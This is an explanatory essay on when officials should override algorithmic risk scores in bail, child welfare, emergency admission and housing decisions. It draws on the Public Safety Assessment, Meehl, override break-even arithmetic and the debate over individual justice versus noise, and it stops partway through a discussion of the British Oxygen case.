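# Human Discretion over Algorithmic Recommendations in Official Decisions

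## What it means to keep discretion over an algorithm's output

Judges, probation officers, child welfare workers and many other officials now consult an algorithm's output when they decide cases. The algorithm, or tool, uses a few recorded facts about a person to produce a score, which estimates from the outcomes of past cases how likely that person is to, for example, miss a court date or be arrested again. A rule may then turn the score into a recommendation. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and notes that in high-stakes settings such as criminal justice and child welfare, a person typically makes the final decision already. That official has discretion, which is the authority to choose among lawful decisions after weighing the facts of the case.

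In an invented example, police arrest a thirty-year-old man for shoplifting. He has no convictions, but he missed two hearings within the past two years in an earlier case that the prosecutor later dropped. The court's tool counts missed hearings, and because of those two it recommends that the judge keep him in jail until trial. At the bail hearing, his lawyer gives the judge discharge papers showing that he was in hospital on both dates.

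The hospital stay is an omitted factor, a fact relevant to the decision that the tool does not take as input, and the judge has to decide how much weight to give it. It removes most of the man's blame for the missed hearings, but the tool does not estimate blame, and a man who has twice missed court because of illness could fall ill again. Sending his sister a reminder might do more good than jailing him. In weighing these points, the judge uses private information, meaning whatever an official knows about a case and the tool does not. Private information includes solid evidence, such as a discharge paper, but also impressions as unreliable as a dislike of the way the man answers questions.

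Judging whether the tool fits the case is a different task. Suppose the man were seventeen and the prosecutor had charged him as an adult. The court should not have scored him at all, so the judge would have no fact to add to his score. A tool's intended purpose is the use, population and setting for which its makers designed and tested it, and it can be narrow. Courts in many parts of the United States use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to estimate whether a person awaiting trial will miss a hearing, face a new arrest or face a new arrest for violence. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the PSA, limits the tool to adults whom police have booked into jail and whose cases are still open. It excludes people charged with an offence allegedly committed in custody and people accused of a technical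 violation of probation.

A mismatch between what an algorithm scores and what a judge needs to know can be hard to spot. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores a person charged with domestic violence only for the general likelihood of any new offence or any violent one. A judge who fears for a particular partner wants to know the risk to that partner, which the PSA does not estimate.

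Discretion also requires authority. If a statute bound the judge to the recommendation, the judge could read the discharge papers, believe every word and still have to send the man to jail. Utah Courts say in their *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* that judges need not follow the PSA's recommendation. A judge who releases the man against the recommendation overrides the tool. This is a downward override because the result is milder than the tool recommended; jailing someone it had marked for release would be an upward override. But authority alone is of little use, because a judge whose file shows only the figure 2 beside "missed hearings" has no reason to depart from the recommendation.

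An official can also keep discretion while agreeing with the tool. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, a study of Canadian administrative law, treats discretion as a duty as well as a power. It is a process of reasoned decision-making that considers the factors the legislature has made relevant and those the context reveals. In McCann's hypothetical, an animal shelter feeds adoption forms to an algorithm that suggests approval, rejection or a further look. An employee reads the suggestion, checks the answers the algorithm has highlighted, looks over the rest of the form, finds no reason to depart from the suggestion, and follows it. For McCann, that employee has exercised discretion. The bail case is harder because the shelter employee has everything needed on the form, whereas no form records the hospital stay. A judge who conscientiously rechecked every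 input would still find two missed hearings, as the tool had counted them.

### From court record to decision

The PSA's scoring rules are public, so one can follow the man's case through a real tool. A member of the court's staff first collects his records. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research allows only administrative data at this stage and bars anything the person reports about himself. A missed hearing counts if the court responded to it, for instance by issuing a warrant, but not if records confirm that he was in jail or prison that day. There is no such exception for being in hospital. The manual discusses a nearly identical case, in which a person explains in an interview that he was in hospital and physically unable to attend. The failure still counts, but staff can bring the explanation to the judge's attention. The lack of a hospital exception is therefore deliberate. Fixed definitions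 keep the score consistent with the research behind it, and the judge is expected to consider what they leave out.

The tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give 4 points towards the failure-to-appear score and 2 towards the new-arrest score for two or more missed hearings in the past two years. The man gets no other points because he is over 22, has no pending charge and has no convictions. Another table converts the points into scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the least favourable.

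| | Both missed hearings counted | Neither counted |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-to-appear points | 4 | 0 |
| Failure-to-appear score | 4 | 1 |
| New-arrest points | 2 | 0 |
| New-arrest score | 2 | 1 |

The two hospital stays account for the whole difference. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, people who scored 1 on both scales succeeded about 90 percent of the time in the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA. The man's chance may not be 90 percent, because most people with a clean record have not recently been in hospital twice. The judge has to decide which group to compare him with, without a table for doing so.

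A score becomes a recommendation only when somebody attaches an action to it. With the PSA, local policymakers do this through a grid called the Release Conditions Matrix, which assigns a level of supervision to each pair of scores. They choose each level with a typical person in mind, and at first without knowing how people with those scores behave locally. Unlike the invented tool, the PSA itself recommends neither release nor detention, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. The initiative's guidance also keeps detention out of the grid, on the ground that a judge should order it only under the legal criteria and after a hearing. The guidance avoids the word "recommendation" and calls the conditions "presumptive," meaning a starting point for use in the absence of further information. Utah's courts do call them a recommendation when addressing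 the public. The difference may be slight for the judge, who either way has a proposed outcome on the page before the lawyers have spoken.

Software can handle the remaining steps. The *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores, applies the local grid and prepares the report that goes to court, where the judge decides.

Officials can lose discretion at each of these points, most of which come well before the hearing. Designers decide what counts, for example that being in jail excuses a missed hearing but being in hospital does not. McCann observes that such choices set policy, often only implicitly, and that the engineers who make them are not accountable to the people affected. Whoever sets the cut-off for detention has to weigh the harm of jailing people who would have come back to court against the harm of releasing people who would not. To the judge, that value judgement then looks like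 a fact about the defendant. According to McCann, if an agency demands more decisions per day than anyone could make unaided, officials may also have no opinion of their own to weigh against the tool's recommendation. Even sensible guidance both encourages and limits discretion. Under the PSA's matrix guide, judges should consider employment, housing, family life and what the defence has to say, but courts should also limit the kinds of situation in which they make exceptions, so that exceptions do not overshadow the rule.

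Other well-studied tools work similarly. COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe, gives judges an estimate of how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. The federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) helps US probation officers estimate the risk that a person under supervision will reoffend and decide how closely to supervise them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. Child welfare staff in one Pennsylvania county use this estimate when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

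### The pull between rules and individuals

The officials who receive these scores are what the political scientist Michael Lipsky, in *Street-level Bureaucracy*, called street-level bureaucrats. These are public employees, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges, who deal directly with people and decide their cases one by one. In his account, the public expects them to respond to each individual, but caseloads and thin resources push them to process people through routines and stereotypes. He contrasted them with a drill sergeant, who gets soldiers to march in step without knowing anything about them and is not troubled by this. Street-level workers, he argued, come to defend their routines as part of the job. He attributed this mainly to the structure of the work, so he doubted that better-educated recruits or more training would change it.

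A second strain is that the public makes conflicting demands of officials. Green, drawing on Lipsky, argues that officials must treat everyone equally, which calls for fixed rules, and must also respond to the particular case, which calls for departing from them, so doing more of one means doing less of the other. If the bail judge excuses the hospital stay, a colleague will have to decide whether to excuse a broken-down bus, and then a sick child. Treatment becomes less equal each time one judge accepts an excuse that another refuses, but if judges refuse every excuse, the man in the example loses his liberty.

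Governments adopt algorithmic tools partly to make officials more consistent, and then cite the officials' discretion as protection against the tools' mistakes. Green found this emphasis on discretion in all ten of the surveyed documents on American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. Northpointe wrote that agencies should encourage staff to override COMPAS where appropriate, and Allegheny County insisted that its supervisors have "full discretion" over which calls to screen in. Lipsky's account gives some reason to doubt that such assurances describe the daily work. Relying on a score is a convenient routine, and an official with forty files left to read might do so whatever the policy says. But Lipsky also found that workers form private ideas of what their job is for and hold to them rigidly, so some officials could instead ignore a tool that serves a different idea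 of the job.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output without enough scrutiny, even against contrary evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments with automated aids, describes two kinds of error that result from it. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, the judge has the discharge papers but still detains the man because the report proposes detention. An omission error is failing to act because the aid raised no alarm. For example, another defendant has a low score and no warning flag, so the judge does not read the part of the police report that describes his threats against a witness. The review also covers complacency, a related lapse that appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and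 simple practice does not overcome it. Much of this research grew out of work on pilots and other machine operators, so separate evidence is needed on how far it applies to courtrooms, where lawyers on both sides can dispute the report.

The opposite failing is unwarranted distrust, which researchers on automation call disuse. A judge who has caught the tool in an error over the hospital stays might disregard it in the next twenty cases, even though it was right in most of them. Green cites experiments in which people discounted accurate advice from algorithms and others in which they relied on inaccurate advice. Because people make both errors, the number of overrides is weak evidence of how well an official uses discretion. An official who never departs from the tool may be paying no attention, or may have examined a run of ordinary cases carefully and found nothing to correct. Frequent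 overrides are just as ambiguous, so one has to know whether the official departed from the tool in the right cases.

### At the moment of decision, or afterwards

Discretion here means the official's discretion when receiving the output and making the decision. Review on appeal is a separate safeguard, a distinction Green also makes. Many data protection laws that restrict fully automated decisions let a person request human review after a decision goes against them. A reviewer may have more time and a fuller file than a bail judge. But Green argues that the person has to know the right exists and have the means to use it, and that the harm has usually begun by then. If a higher court reads the discharge papers a month later, the man has already spent that month in jail and may have lost his job, both of which the first judge could have prevented.

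The bail example shows discretion under favorable conditions, because the omitted fact is true and relevant, and the judge learns it in time. Officials also hear false excuses, give weight to facts that predict nothing, and have prejudices of their own. Green interprets the evidence from American courts as showing that judges mostly make worse decisions when they override release recommendations. The people affected also want different things: the defendant who waits at home or in a cell, the person whom a released defendant goes on to hurt, and the child in a house that nobody visited. An official's power to depart from a tool may help one of them at the expense of another. This leaves open whether decisions improve when officials use that power, and for whom.

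## When an override improves a decision

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, so a formula based on his habits predicts that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should override the formula and put his chance of going near zero.

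Meehl nonetheless sided mostly with the formula, and closed his book with the warning that "always the actuary will have the final word." He accepted that an expert may notice something unusual that a formula leaves out. But as Recht explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), he wanted a count of how often the expert had been right when claiming that a case was different. Where the formula had the better record, Meehl would ignore the expert.

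Meehl made the point again in a 1989 *Science* article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. They wrote that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones.

A broken leg is a poor guide to ordinary cases because it is easy to verify and nearly decisive. Most of what a judge learns at a bail hearing is weaker evidence. A new job, a mother in the public gallery or a sullen manner may have little bearing on whether a defendant returns to court, yet each can make him seem different from others with the same score. Almost every defendant has some such detail, so a judge who treats each one as decisive will override the algorithm constantly.

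Formulas also have a strong record against experts. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess, working with the Illinois parole board, gave each prisoner a point for every favourable factor out of 21, such as having held a job. He then compared his predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would succeed on parole, they were right about 85 and 80 percent of the time, and Burgess was right about 86 percent of the time. When they predicted a violation, they were right about 30 and 51 percent of the time, and Burgess about 51 percent. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain," while Burgess's method produced a prediction for everybody. Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 comparisons from many fields. By Recht's summary, formulas did clearly better than experts in 46 percent of them, about equally well in 48 percent, and clearly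 worse in fewer than 6 percent.

Recht thinks formulas win these contests almost by definition. In Meehl's version, the formula and the expert get the same data, and researchers judge both by their average score. Suppose 40 percent of the defendants in a group with identical data miss court. Because the data are identical, Meehl's rules require a single prediction, p, for the whole group. A common penalty for a forecast is the squared distance between p and the outcome, with a missed hearing counting as 1 and an appearance as 0. The average penalty is 0.4(1 − p)² + 0.6p², which is smallest when p is 0.4. The best forecast is therefore the group's own rate, which a formula can find by counting past cases, as long as the future resembles the past.

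An expert with the same data can at best match that forecast. An expert who also knows about the hospital stays in the bail example can improve on it, because that knowledge splits the group into two smaller groups with different rates. Comparisons that give experts and algorithms the same data therefore do not measure how much officials gain from information only they have.

### Crossing the threshold

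X stands for the facts that both the tool and the official have, V for the official's private information, and Y for the outcome, such as whether a defendant misses court. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) use the same model in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, with U for private information. The tool estimates P(Y | X), the share of people with the same recorded facts who miss court. An official who understood the private information perfectly would use P(Y | X, V), the share among people who also have the same V.

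An override helps only if V moves the estimate across the decision threshold, so a better estimate does not always call for a different decision. Suppose a court jails anyone whose chance of missing a hearing exceeds 30 percent, and its tool estimates a 40 percent chance for the man with the discharge papers. If people with his record and a sound medical excuse miss court 35 percent of the time, the papers are true and relevant, but his chance is still above the threshold and the judge should follow the recommendation. Information that raised the estimate to 70 percent would also leave the decision unchanged. If people with his record and excuse miss court 20 percent of the time, however, the judge should release him.

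Private information about one person also changes the risk estimate for everyone else with the same score. If the tool's 40 percent estimate is accurate, it is the average for all people with the same recorded facts. Suppose a quarter of them have a medical excuse and miss court 20 percent of the time. The other three-quarters must then miss court about 47 percent of the time for the average to be 40. A judge who hears good excuses from some defendants should therefore assume that the risk for those without one is somewhat higher than their score.

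All this assumes that the official reads V correctly. Alur and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using an invented outcome that is the sum of X, V and chance. Their algorithm has only X but gives it exactly the right weight. Their expert has both X and V but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and adds random error. Under some plausible assumptions, the algorithm forecasts much better than the expert, even though the expert's forecast contains information about V that the algorithm lacks. As an example of random error in real decisions, they cite Eren and Mocan (2018), who found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

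### Corrections and spoiled decisions

Suppose a tool makes the right recommendation in 800 of 1,000 cases, and each case allows only two decisions, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right result. If an official overrides 100 recommendations at random, one in five of them will be wrong, the same rate as in the full set. The official will correct 20 errors but reverse 80 correct recommendations. Correct decisions will fall from 800 to 740, and accuracy from 80 to 74 percent.

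An official who chooses well which recommendations to override is more likely to catch the tool's errors than one who overrides at random. An override corrects an error if the tool was wrong and creates one if it was right, so overrides correct more errors than they create only when the tool was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

| Tool errors among 100 overridden cases | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Accuracy over 1,000 cases |
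|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (chosen at random) | 20 | 80 | 74% |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 78% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 82% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

An official whose 100 overrides include 40 tool errors is finding errors at twice the rate of chance. That requires useful information, but accuracy still falls because fewer than half of the overrides correct an error. Meehl could therefore accept that experts notice things formulas omit and still advise against letting them overrule the formula. The break-even share is one-half however good the tool is, but a better tool makes it harder to reach. If a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, an official who overrides 100 cases cannot raise accuracy even by catching all 50 errors.

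Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, but few people would consider them equally bad. Suppose that releasing someone who then misses court does three times as much harm as jailing someone who would have come back. A downward override then prevents one unit of harm if the tool was wrong and causes three if it was right. Downward overrides therefore reduce harm overall only if e is greater than 3(1 − e), so the tool must have been wrong in more than 75 percent of them. For upward overrides the harms are reversed, and the tool need only have been wrong in more than 25 percent. In general, if R is the harm of a wrong release and D the harm of a wrong detention, the break-even share is R/(R + D) for downward overrides and D/(R + D) for upward ones.

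With these weights, overrides can raise both accuracy and harm, or lower both. If a judge makes 100 downward overrides and 60 are right, accuracy rises, but the overrides prevent 60 units of harm and cause 120. If a judge makes 100 upward overrides and only 40 are right, accuracy falls, but the overrides prevent 120 units of harm and cause 60.

The relative harms of the two errors also determine where the tool's threshold should lie. If releasing someone who then misses court does three times as much harm as jailing someone who would have returned, jailing does less expected harm than release when the chance of missing court, p, exceeds 25 percent, because 3p is then greater than 1 − p. A tool with this weighting will recommend jail for people with a 26 percent chance of missing court, although 74 percent of them would return. If a judge releases a hundred such people and 74 return, the tool's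 prediction was accurate, though the judge might conclude that it was badly wrong. By this weighting, the releases did slightly more harm than jailing all hundred would have done.

A judge may disagree with how the recommendations weigh a needless month in jail against a missed hearing. A judge who considers them equally bad would set the threshold at a 50 percent chance of a missed hearing, and would override many recommendations without knowing anything the tool omits. Counting errors cannot settle this disagreement because it is about values.

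Errors are difficult to count because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. A court can check what happened after overrides that were more lenient than the tool's recommendation, but it has to estimate what would have happened without the stricter ones. The count also assumes that the tool predicts the outcome the decision should be based on, and some tools predict the wrong one.

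### Testing for information the tool lacks

An official whose overrides make decisions less accurate may have no useful information that the tool lacks, or may have some and use it badly. An agency that restricts overrides loses little in the first case but discards useful information in the second. Comparing the official's accuracy with the tool's cannot show which explanation is correct.

Alur and colleagues devised a test of whether decision-makers use information outside the recorded data, and it does not require measuring V. Doctors might admit one of two patients with identical recorded data and send the other home. If they had only that data to go on, they chose between the patients by chance. Across many such pairs, swapping the two decisions should then improve the doctors' record as often as it worsens it. If swaps usually make the record worse, the doctors must have distinguished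 the patients by something outside the data.

The researchers test the hypothesis that the expert's decision and Y are independent once X is known. They match cases into pairs that are as similar as possible in X, toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the decisions, and calculate the error rate of the resulting dataset. They do this 1,000 times. If very few of the shuffled datasets have an error rate as low as the real dataset's, they reject the hypothesis.

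They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Guidelines suggest that a patient who scores 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending a patient home as a mistake if the patient died or came back and was admitted within 30 days. They then compared the doctors' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

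| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than every rule in the table. But they were clearly trying not to send home anyone in danger, and as in bail decisions, it matters that one kind of error is more harmful than the other. Only about 42 percent of the patients needed admission. Compared with the doctors, admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have avoided roughly 190 needless admissions and sent home about 15 more patients who needed care. A hospital should therefore prefer the doctors' decisions only if it considers one missed patient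 worse than about a dozen needless admissions. This ratio is rough because it depends on a one-percentage-point difference between rounded figures.

The swaps gave a much clearer result. In 44 of the 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, the two patients differed in both decision and outcome. A swap could change the number of errors only in these pairs. It increased errors in 42 of them and reduced errors in 2, whereas chance would have produced a roughly even split. The doctors were therefore using information that no algorithm could extract from those nine inputs. Alur and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have considered blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score omits these drugs, and a patient who has seldom seen a doctor may have no record of taking them.

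So the doctors had useful private information and were still less accurate than a simple rule. The test shows that this information exists, but not how much it could improve decisions or whether a doctor who overrides the score will usually be right. It also needs many cases that are alike in X, and these become scarce as a tool uses more facts. Finally, it assumes that the decision does not change the outcome. This was less of a problem in the hospital study, because a specialist usually made the later choice about urgent treatment and the records showed which discharged patients came back. It would be a severe problem for bail, because a defendant in jail cannot miss court, and swapping two decisions on paper would not change the outcomes that the real decisions had caused.

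Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgement can improve predictions in particular cases that can be identified in advance. Knowing which cases these are is more useful to an agency than knowing who does better on average, because the agency could invite overrides in some kinds of case and discourage them in others.

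Such cases are hard to identify by comparing only patients with identical inputs to the score. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) divided 2,893 of the same emergency patients into 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a handful of members. Across all the groups, the doctors' decisions contained information that the inputs did not, but the groups were too small to show for which patients. When the researchers instead grouped patients by score, the doctors' decisions still helped to predict the outcome for most scores, including those just above and below the recommended threshold.

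Their solution lies between these two groupings. They call a group of cases indistinguishable if no algorithm from a chosen class can usefully rank its members. Formally, the covariance within the group between the outcome Y and the prediction of any algorithm in the class must be no larger than some small number α. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so when it is near zero, the predictions barely help identify who in the group will have the outcome. The agency picks the class, such as all models simple enough for its staff to understand. Using short decision trees, which sort patients by at most three yes-or-no questions, the researchers reduced more than 5,000 distinct combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups. A hospital could then decide for each group whether to rely on the score or ask the doctor.

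An expert who improves decisions within such a group may have private information, or may combine the recorded facts in a way that no algorithm in the class can. An agency can benefit from the expert's judgement either way, but in the second case a better tool might do just as well.

### When overrides are scarce

The break-even calculation treats each override separately, but officials may be able to make only a limited number, because places in a programme run out or managers tolerate only so many exceptions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, two households need one housing place. The default rule gives it to the worse-off household, and an override gives it to the other. The gain from an override is how much more the other household would benefit from the place, or zero if the worse-off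 household would benefit more. When need and benefit are unrelated, an override would produce a gain in half of the periods on average.

Suppose a caseworker has one override to use over two periods. The best policy can be found by working backwards from the last period, when the caseworker should use the override for any gain because there is no later case to save it for. If half the cases offer a gain, and the mean gain in those cases is 10, an override saved for the last period is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. The caseworker should therefore override in the first period only if the gain is above 5. If the gain is 4, the caseworker should follow the default, even though an override would improve that decision.

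The same reasoning applies with more periods and more overrides. If V(τ, k) is the best total welfare the caseworker can expect with τ periods and k overrides left, the threshold for using one now is V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1), which is what the last of the k overrides would add in the remaining periods. The threshold rises with the number of periods left. If every gain is 10 and two periods remain after this one, the chance of meeting at least one gain is three-quarters, so a single saved override is worth 7.5. The threshold falls as the number of overrides left increases, and is zero when there are enough for every remaining case.

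How often the caseworker should override depends on how the gains are distributed, so a low override rate can reflect good judgement about when to act. In the two-period example, suppose that every gain is 10. All of them clear the threshold of 5, and the caseworker overrides in half of all first-period cases. Now suppose that nine gains in ten are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 91. The mean is still 10 and the threshold still 5, but the caseworker should override in only one first-period case in twenty and otherwise wait. Multiplying every gain by a hundred would also multiply the threshold by a hundred, so these rates would not change. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad family of distributions and for any number of periods and overrides. In their two-period simulations, the best policy was to override in the first period about 35 percent of the time when gains varied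 little, and less than 1 percent of the time when a few gains were enormous.

Meehl worried that people would mistake ordinary cases for broken legs, but the caseworker in this model never does, and knows the size of every gain. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that a caseworker with imperfect knowledge could apply the same kind of threshold to the expected gain. That would mean discounting a hunch by its past reliability before comparing it with the threshold. Calling the results gains is also a contestable judgement, since each override takes a housing place from the household in greater need. Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first would count some of these gains as losses.

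Pokharel and colleagues examined records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014 to see whether caseworkers behave anything like this. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no tool and relied on their own judgement, so the researchers reconstructed a default afterwards by fitting a small decision tree to 34 facts about each household. They treated any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an act of discretion.

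Caseworkers' departures from the tree's predictions varied with the places available. For each additional household that left transitional housing in the previous week, freeing a place, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing fell by about 5 percent. For each additional household that left a shelter, those odds rose by about 3 percent. Moves in the other direction, into transitional housing against the tree's prediction, became less common after shelter exits and perhaps slightly more common after exits from transitional housing, though the last result was weak. These results fit the model, in which a free place makes an override easier. The researchers acknowledge that they fit equally well with the simpler idea that officials respond to scarcity.

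Caseworkers also departed from the tree more often at the start of the week and of the financial year. The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 percent lower in December than in October, when the federal financial year begins. The model predicts early use of overrides when gains are fairly uniform. But weekend staffing could also explain the Monday pattern if difficult cases wait for the full team to return, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

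The St. Louis caseworkers never saw a recommendation, so the records cannot show how they would have treated one. Some of the apparent discretion may also be error in the tree, which summarised years of placements in at most four questions. However, the main estimates changed little when the researchers varied that limit from two to six. The records also do not measure the gain from any placement, so it is unclear whether households were better off when caseworkers departed from their usual pattern.

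## The moral and legal argument for considering each case

Suppose an agency carefully measures the effect of its officials' overrides and finds that they make its decisions slightly less accurate. Meehl would have told the agency to stop the overrides. Some legal scholars would object that an official owes each person a considered decision, even when this doesn't improve the agency's average accuracy.

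Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. People who write a rule or choose a tool's inputs must do so before the cases arrive and cannot list every circumstance that might matter. The PSA's developers, for example, considered hospital stays and left them to the judge, but they probably did not consider a man who missed court because he stopped to pull a driver out of a burning car.

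Some of these facts matter even if they don't help predict anything. A man who missed a hearing because he was in hospital may be as likely to miss the next one as a man who went fishing. But only the man who went fishing did anything wrong, and many people would think it unfair to jail the other because of his record. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, raises a related worry in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024). Predictive models usually assume that past behaviour is the best guide to future behaviour, so they take no account of a person's capacity to break old habits. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) contrasts the population-wide patterns an algorithm relies on with the careful evaluation of one person that has traditionally given a court's judgement its credibility.

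The hearing itself also has some value. Sales points out that letting people put their case acknowledges their worth and lets them experience being listened to by another human being. He cites the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that applying a law to people means respecting them as "beings capable of explaining themselves." A man whose judge must follow the score gets little of that respect, because nothing he says can change the result.

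An obvious reply is that human judgement generalises too. A judge who excuses missed court dates because the defendant was in hospital assumes that discharge papers are usually genuine and that patients can seldom leave a ward to attend court. Without these assumptions, she would have no reason to accept the papers as an excuse. No judge has ever provided individual justice if it rules out all generalisation.

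A weaker version of the argument survives this reply. The judge can choose her generalisations after hearing the facts and ask questions to find out whether they fit this man, whereas a tool applies generalisations that its designers chose beforehand. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, illustrates the difference with the cancer drug vemurafenib, which doctors prescribe only after testing that the patient's cancer has the mutation the drug works on. A score also puts a person in a group, but usually nobody then tests whether the person belongs there, and adding more inputs only makes the group smaller. Williams concludes that even a finely tuned automated system may treat people less individually than an official with a crude general rule and the freedom to depart from it. The comparison overstates the judge's advantage a little, since she can check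 that the man was in hospital but has no test for whether he will come back to court.

### Like cases, different judges

Individual justice can also produce unequal treatment, since one judge may accept an excuse that another refuses. Two men with the same record and equally good papers may both receive individual consideration, yet only one goes to jail because they appeared before different judges.

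In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of variation noise, which they define as unwanted variability in judgements that should ideally be identical. One of their main examples is a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 invented defendants. The judges were unanimous on whether to impose a prison term in only 3 of the 16 cases. They had all read the same descriptions, so private information cannot explain the disagreement.

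The book divides noise among judges into two parts. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others across the board. Pattern noise arises because judges rank cases differently, as when one is hard on fraud and another on violence. If each is measured as a standard deviation, the squares add up:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

If level noise is 3 months of prison and pattern noise is 4 months, total noise is 5 months. A training course that made every judge equally harsh on average would reduce the total only to 4 months. The remaining noise is awkward for supporters of individual justice because it comes from judges responding differently to the particulars of a case. The errors also do not cancel out, since a needless month in jail for one man does not correct the wrongful release of another.

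Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, makes a similar argument for automation in government. Immigration and welfare departments decide so many cases that no official could check a decision against all the earlier ones, but software can apply the same rule every time. Officials may also act on a whim without noticing.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, challenges the legal argument. European law has adopted a right to a human decision, and American law is moving the same way, but Huq complains that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examines the possible moral justifications for the right, finds each inadequate, and proposes a right to better decisions instead, whether people or machines make them. On this view, a tool that releases more of the defendants who would have returned to court serves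 them better than a sympathetic judge who releases fewer.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the motives for the European right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts." He would replace it with other ways of fostering human agency. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, values discretion more highly but warns that human oversight could become an "empty procedural shell" that agencies cite to justify their algorithms and that protects nobody. This warning is a good argument against token oversight but a weaker one against review by a judge who has time to read the case papers and the power to act on them.

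Treating like cases alike still requires someone to decide which cases are alike. A tool that counts only missed hearings will always give the same score to a man who missed one because he was in hospital and a man who missed one to go fishing. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recognise that removing noise leaves shared errors in place. They define average squared error as noise squared plus bias squared, where bias is the average error. They also accept that people want to be treated as individuals, that reducing noise is sometimes not worthwhile, and that a fact as decisive as the broken leg in Meehl's example justifies an override.

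Defenders of discretion make concessions too. Williams grants that officials act on hunches and prejudices, and finds it hard to see more systematic and consistent decisions as a step in the wrong direction. Koulu notes that wider discretion brings a greater risk of arbitrary decisions. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the inference that machines would decide better because human judgement is so flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which can be true even if people often decide badly.

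Whether officials should consider each case individually depends largely on what is being decided. McCann treats the choice between certainty and a good fit to the individual case as a political one, within constitutional limits. British Columbia's legislature has allowed the minister to allocate some hunting permits by lottery, and hunters lose little if no official considers their circumstances. Vancouver issues a dog licence to any owner who supplies the required information and pays. But the city also requires muzzles for aggressive dogs, and someone has to judge whether a particular dog is aggressive. The case for individual judgment is much stronger when the decision is whether to jail a person before trial than when it is whether to muzzle a dog.

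### A policy and a willingness to listen

English courts had reached a compromise between consistency and individual treatment well before officials had risk scores. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, reported in 1971, a ministry with the power to subsidise new industrial equipment refused to pay for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders at roughly £20 each. The House of Lords ruled against the company, holding that an authority with discretion may adopt a policy, even one so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it is willing to listen to someone with something new to say.

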